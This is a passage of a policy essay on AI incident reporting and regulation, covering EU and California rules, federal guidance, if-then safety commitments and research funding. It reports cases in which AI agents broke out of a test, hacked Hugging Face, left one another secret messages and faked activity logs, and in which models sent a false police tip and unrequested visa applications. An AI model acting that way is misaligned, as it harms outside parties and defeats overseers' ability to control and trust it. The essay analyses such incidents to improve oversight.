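Casper and colleagues use food to illustrate the difference between process and substantive regulation. Requiring companies to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation, because it governs how they work. Banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, because it limits what they can sell. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these usually cost less and produce the missing evidence.

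The table above leaves out the value of that evidence. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance that the yearly risk of the disaster is 1%, and a 20% chance that it is 20%. The average is 4.8%, too low to justify the ban. If the government learned the risk was 20%, it would impose the ban and gain $5 billion a year. A 20% chance of that gain is worth $1 billion a year. Even if the reporting rule had only a 1 in 20 chance of revealing the true figure, the information would be worth $50 million a year, five times what the rule costs.

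Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures of this kind:

| Purpose | Measures |
|---|---|
| Build expertise in government | A national institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems |
| Find out what companies are developing | Registration of the most advanced models, basic facts about each model and its intended uses, and records of computing power |
| Make companies examine the risks | Internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, and documents on security and on how to shut models down |
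| Let other people check | Access to these documents for officials and, with redactions, the public; power for courts to compare a company's documents with its competitors'; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports; and labels on AI-made content |

None of these measures requires the government to decide in advance which risk is most serious. Together they would also change companies' incentives to record dangers. An engineer who writes down a danger may create evidence against her employer. But if every company had to produce such documents and courts could compare them, a company that had documented little would look worse than its competitors.

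Casper and colleagues also use the distinction to defend rules that apply only to models above a certain threshold of computing power or cost. Newsom objected that SB 1047 would miss cheap but dangerous models and burden large, harmless ones. Those errors are serious when a rule restricts what companies may release, but if it only requires them to register a model, including a harmless one just creates some unnecessary paperwork.

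In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and partly adopted five. The United States had fully adopted only one, the institute. California's SB 53 has since added incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

The 17 academics who wanted strong evidence before highly committal policies also support parts of this programme. Casper and colleagues note that the academics' 2024 statement called for a registry, evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, but gave regulators no particular role in them. They also found the statement's milestones too vague to be useful, and the AI Risk Repository had arguably already met the first, a taxonomy of risks. The later *Science* article recommended that governments make major AI companies disclose more, so both groups now support some compulsory process rules. They still differ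 mainly over how much evidence a substantive rule should require.

### Would these rules cost too much, or lead to worse ones?

Companies may object that 15 new requirements would be burdensome. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are much less burdensome than bans, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments. This answers the objection well for those three companies, but less well for a smaller developer without a compliance department.

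Badly designed rules can also waste effort. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, points out that sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them serve different purposes. It warns that rules that don't separate these purposes may be too broad to act on. The Forum's members have an interest in narrow rules, but the warning is sensible, because a company that has just discovered an attack needs to tell the victim within hours, while a full analysis can wait.

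In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) suggest several ways to reduce the burden of reporting. A company could send a short notice while it deals with an incident and a full report afterwards. It could file regular reports on its unreleased models instead of rushing one out before each launch. For some purposes, the government could accept anonymous or combined figures. They also warn that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, it has a reason to do fewer or weaker assessments. The law therefore needs to set a minimum standard for the assessments.

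Another objection to process rules is that once companies have to register models and report incidents, officials will have the information they need to impose stricter rules or sue. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people that stricter rules were necessary, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from information.

Their reply holds only if people interpret the evidence correctly, and a count of incidents can easily mislead them, as the 55% rise did. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach is steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. A partial remedy is to make companies also report the denominator, such as the total number of agent runs. Ten escapes in a thousand runs would call for a very different response from ten in a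 billion.

### Who has to report what, and when?

The table compares the main duties to report AI incidents in the European Union and California. The shorter EU deadlines for general-purpose models come from a code of practice that companies can choose to sign.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
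| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore qualify. But companies that sell such tools won't have to report it until the delayed high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

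California's law is narrower, because it concentrates on catastrophic risk. It covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such risks by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
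3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

According to Arnold and Llerena, New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in exactly the same way.

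### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The breach caused no known deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, so only the clause on deception could have applied.

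Arnold and Llerena had considered that clause in July. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for evaluations probably didn't apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills rather than looking for deception. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased risk of catastrophe, since the breach had done limited damage and hurt nobody.

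In late August, after the hearing, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This additional evidence makes the deception easier to prove, but a company could still argue that the breach did not demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to report only if it already knows whether an agent meant to deceive anyone, or how much danger the agent posed, even though the company might need an investigation to find out. Their objection is convincing, and a reporting rule should instead depend on facts that a company can establish within days, such as whether an agent reached a computer system it had no permission to use.

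The Office of Emergency Services defended the law by pointing out that it was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is fair, since the state would learn little about AI from an ordinary stolen password. But in this incident, models broke out of a test and attacked another company, and a law on catastrophic risk should collect warnings of that kind. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

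OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company has now asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

### Proposals for better reports

OpenAI did notify the European authorities of the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the AI governance think tank published on 18 September 2026. But EU law does not require an independent investigation of such an incident or make developers routinely share what they learn. GovAI makes seven proposals:

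1. Make companies report near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to their source.
5. Specify what data developers must keep.
6. Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

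The Hugging Face case supports several of these. The agents were part of a test of unreleased technology, which a law limited to released products would not cover. Five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack and OpenAI's admission that its agents were responsible, so better tracing could have helped. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to an 18-day period beginning on 26 June, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. An investigator with legal powers wouldn't have needed to accept those limits.

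Legal protection is the most difficult proposal. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what engineers knew, and when, could be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent another incident. But if the protection is too generous, a careless company could escape responsibility by filing a report.

American aviation offers a possible compromise. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA can't punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats the choice between a regulator and an agency without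 regulatory powers as a central part of the design. An AI company might disclose more to an agency that can't regulate it, but only a regulator could order the company to fix a problem.

AI companies already share some information voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement in practice.

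### The federal guidance of October 2026

The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the federal guidance of 16 October, which covers incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. A control near miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

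A control incident doesn't have to harm anyone or even affect anyone outside the company. To Hoefer, the visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted look like a control incident. In the terminology used for harms, they would be at most a near miss. Officials who add control incidents to a list of harms will therefore need to count them separately, or the total will include events that harmed no one.

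The guidance leaves out cases caused primarily by an attacker's instructions. If a criminal tricks an agent into stealing data, the theft is a security problem, but it doesn't show that the agent would exceed its limits without being tricked.

The agencies recommend ten practices, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* groups under preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The agencies advise developers to keep logs that agents can't alter, work out what went wrong, and confirm that they have contained the problem before letting agents resume work. These practices address the faked logs in OpenAI's case particularly well, but they are voluntary.

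Even a compulsory reporting deadline helps little if nobody notices the incident. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it only in late September and told the police in early October. California's 15-day limit runs from discovery, so a company could meet it and still report an event more than two months after it happened.

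Federal policy was still changing after the guidance came out. The White House task force had already called disclosure a national security obligation, according to Aydogan. But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that on 17 October the task force's head, Jay Clayton, described a reporting process that officials were still designing and that might include mandatory requirements. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a news page run by the software company Emergent, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. If this is correct, the federal government is moving toward GovAI's sixth proposal before making reporting compulsory.

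In the longer term, NIST also plans to update its main incident guidance, possibly with one part on cybersecurity and another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). The update would extend the guidance to organisations that use AI, as well as those that develop it.

In autumn 2026, the Slovenian newspaper Delo reported in *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* that no US federal law required AI companies to report safety incidents, and that bills to require it had stalled in Congress. It also reported that the main American agency for testing AI had a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AISI. Incident reports are of limited use if the agency receiving them can't afford to investigate them.

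### Commitments made in advance

An if-then commitment sets out a response before the evidence arrives. For example, a company might promise that if tests show a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has safeguards that reliably prevent this. People who disagree about whether any model will ever reach that point can still agree on what to do if one does. Such a commitment would also have helped in 1976, when nobody had stated what evidence would justify changing the plan for the flu vaccine.

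The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a company that tests its models every six months would see that length grow to about 2.4 times its previous level between tests. If the company considers tasks of 20 hours dangerous, it should set its trigger at about eight hours or test more often.

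Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one of the best-known sets of if-then commitments. Under it, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards without waiting for proof that the model had crossed a threshold, let alone for a recorded harm. This was a good result for the approach.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge and would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

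The change is reasonable in one respect: if one company pauses while its competitors release equally dangerous models, the pause prevents very little harm. In the formula above, s falls towards zero. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and a commitment is supposed to hold even when keeping it becomes difficult. The case suggests that voluntary commitments can work for safeguards a company can afford, but are unreliable for a pause that would let competitors get ahead. A law that applied to all the companies would remove much of this problem, at least within one country.

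OpenAI's classification of GPT-5.3-Codex shows how the wording of a framework can affect which safeguards a developer applies. In February 2026, OpenAI treated the model as having "high" cyber capability as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required. OpenAI answered that those safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex did not. It admitted that the framework was ambiguous, as Fortune (2026) reported.

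OpenAI's reading may have been right, but the company wrote the commitment, judged whether the model had triggered it, and decided what the words meant. SB 53 reduces this problem a little, because large developers in California have to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. But the law doesn't require the commitments in a framework to be demanding, and developers can rewrite them if they publish the new version and their reasons.

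The next test went better. In August, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "critical" level, at which it could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. It confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and began a limited release two days later. The pause is evidence that a precautionary classification can change what a company does. But the pause came a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI was under heavy public pressure, so the commitment may not have been the only reason for it.

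If-then commitments work best when someone other than the company can check both the test and the response. Even then, the response won't be triggered if the tests miss a danger, either because the model hides its abilities or because nobody thought to test for that danger.

### How should research money be divided?

Research funders face a similar problem, but they can support many projects at once. One common method, which the charity 80,000 Hours and others in effective altruism have popularised, ranks problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do, neglectedness is how little other people spend on it, and tractability is how much progress extra work would bring. With suitable units, multiplying the three gives the good an extra dollar would do.

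For example, suppose again that deepfake fraud costs $1 billion a year and that an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion. Suppose also that funders spend $100 million a year on research into AI fraud and $10 million on AI-assisted pandemics, and that raising each budget by 10% would reduce fraud losses by 1% and the pandemic risk that AI adds by 0.5%. All of these numbers are invented.

| Problem | Expected yearly loss | Cost of a 10% increase | Loss prevented | Return per extra dollar |
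|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $1 |
| Pandemic, if AI adds 1 in 1,000 a year | $10 billion | $1 million | $50 million | $50 |
| Pandemic, if AI adds 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $1 million | $5 million | $5 |
| Pandemic, if AI adds 1 in a million | $10 million | $1 million | $50,000 | 5 cents |

At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the two problems have the same expected loss, but pandemic research does five times as much good per dollar because so few people fund it. Ranking by harm alone would miss this difference. O'Brien and colleagues' survey of research areas multiplied importance by tractability but left out neglectedness, so it could favour an area that already had plenty of money. Including neglectedness still requires a probability, though, and because nobody knows the right one for the pandemic, the result ranges from 5 cents to $50.

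A funder can avoid relying on any single estimate by reserving part of its budget, perhaps 20%, for risks without a track record and spending the rest on documented harms. It loses only that 20% if all the unrecorded risks turn out to be imaginary. If one is real, researchers will have started work on it early, when they may learn the most from the first few projects. Open Philanthropy has followed a related practice, dividing its money among different views of what matters most instead of giving it all to the view it finds most likely.

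Nothing in the reserved-share method justifies setting aside 20% rather than 5% or 50%. The method also doesn't help the funder choose among unrecorded risks, which are limitless. A funder could easily spend the whole reserve on whichever catastrophe was most fashionable.

Funders can choose studies by value of information. They ask which decision a study could change, how likely the study is to change it, and how much better the new decision would be. For example, forecasters considered a new trial like the $1.9 million laboratory trial on AI and biology. They said in advance that an alarming result would raise their estimate of the chance of a disastrous outbreak in 2028 from 0.2% to 0.7%.

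Suppose such an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, and new safeguards costing $300 million would prevent 10% of the loss. If the probability of an outbreak is 0.2%, the safeguards would save an expected $200 million, which is less than they cost. If it is 0.7%, they would save $700 million, for a net gain of $400 million. If a new trial has a 5% chance of producing the alarming result, it is worth 5% of that gain, or $20 million, about ten times its cost. Apart from the forecasters' figures and the trial's cost, these numbers are invented.

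A study has no practical value if no plausible result would change what anyone does. A trial of delaying suspicious payments could help a bank decide whether to adopt the practice, but another estimate of how many people have heard of deepfakes wouldn't. Ranking studies by value of information therefore doesn't automatically favour speculative risks. The most useful study of a well-recorded harm may be a test of which remedy works, while for an unrecorded harm it may be a cheap test of whether the harm is possible.
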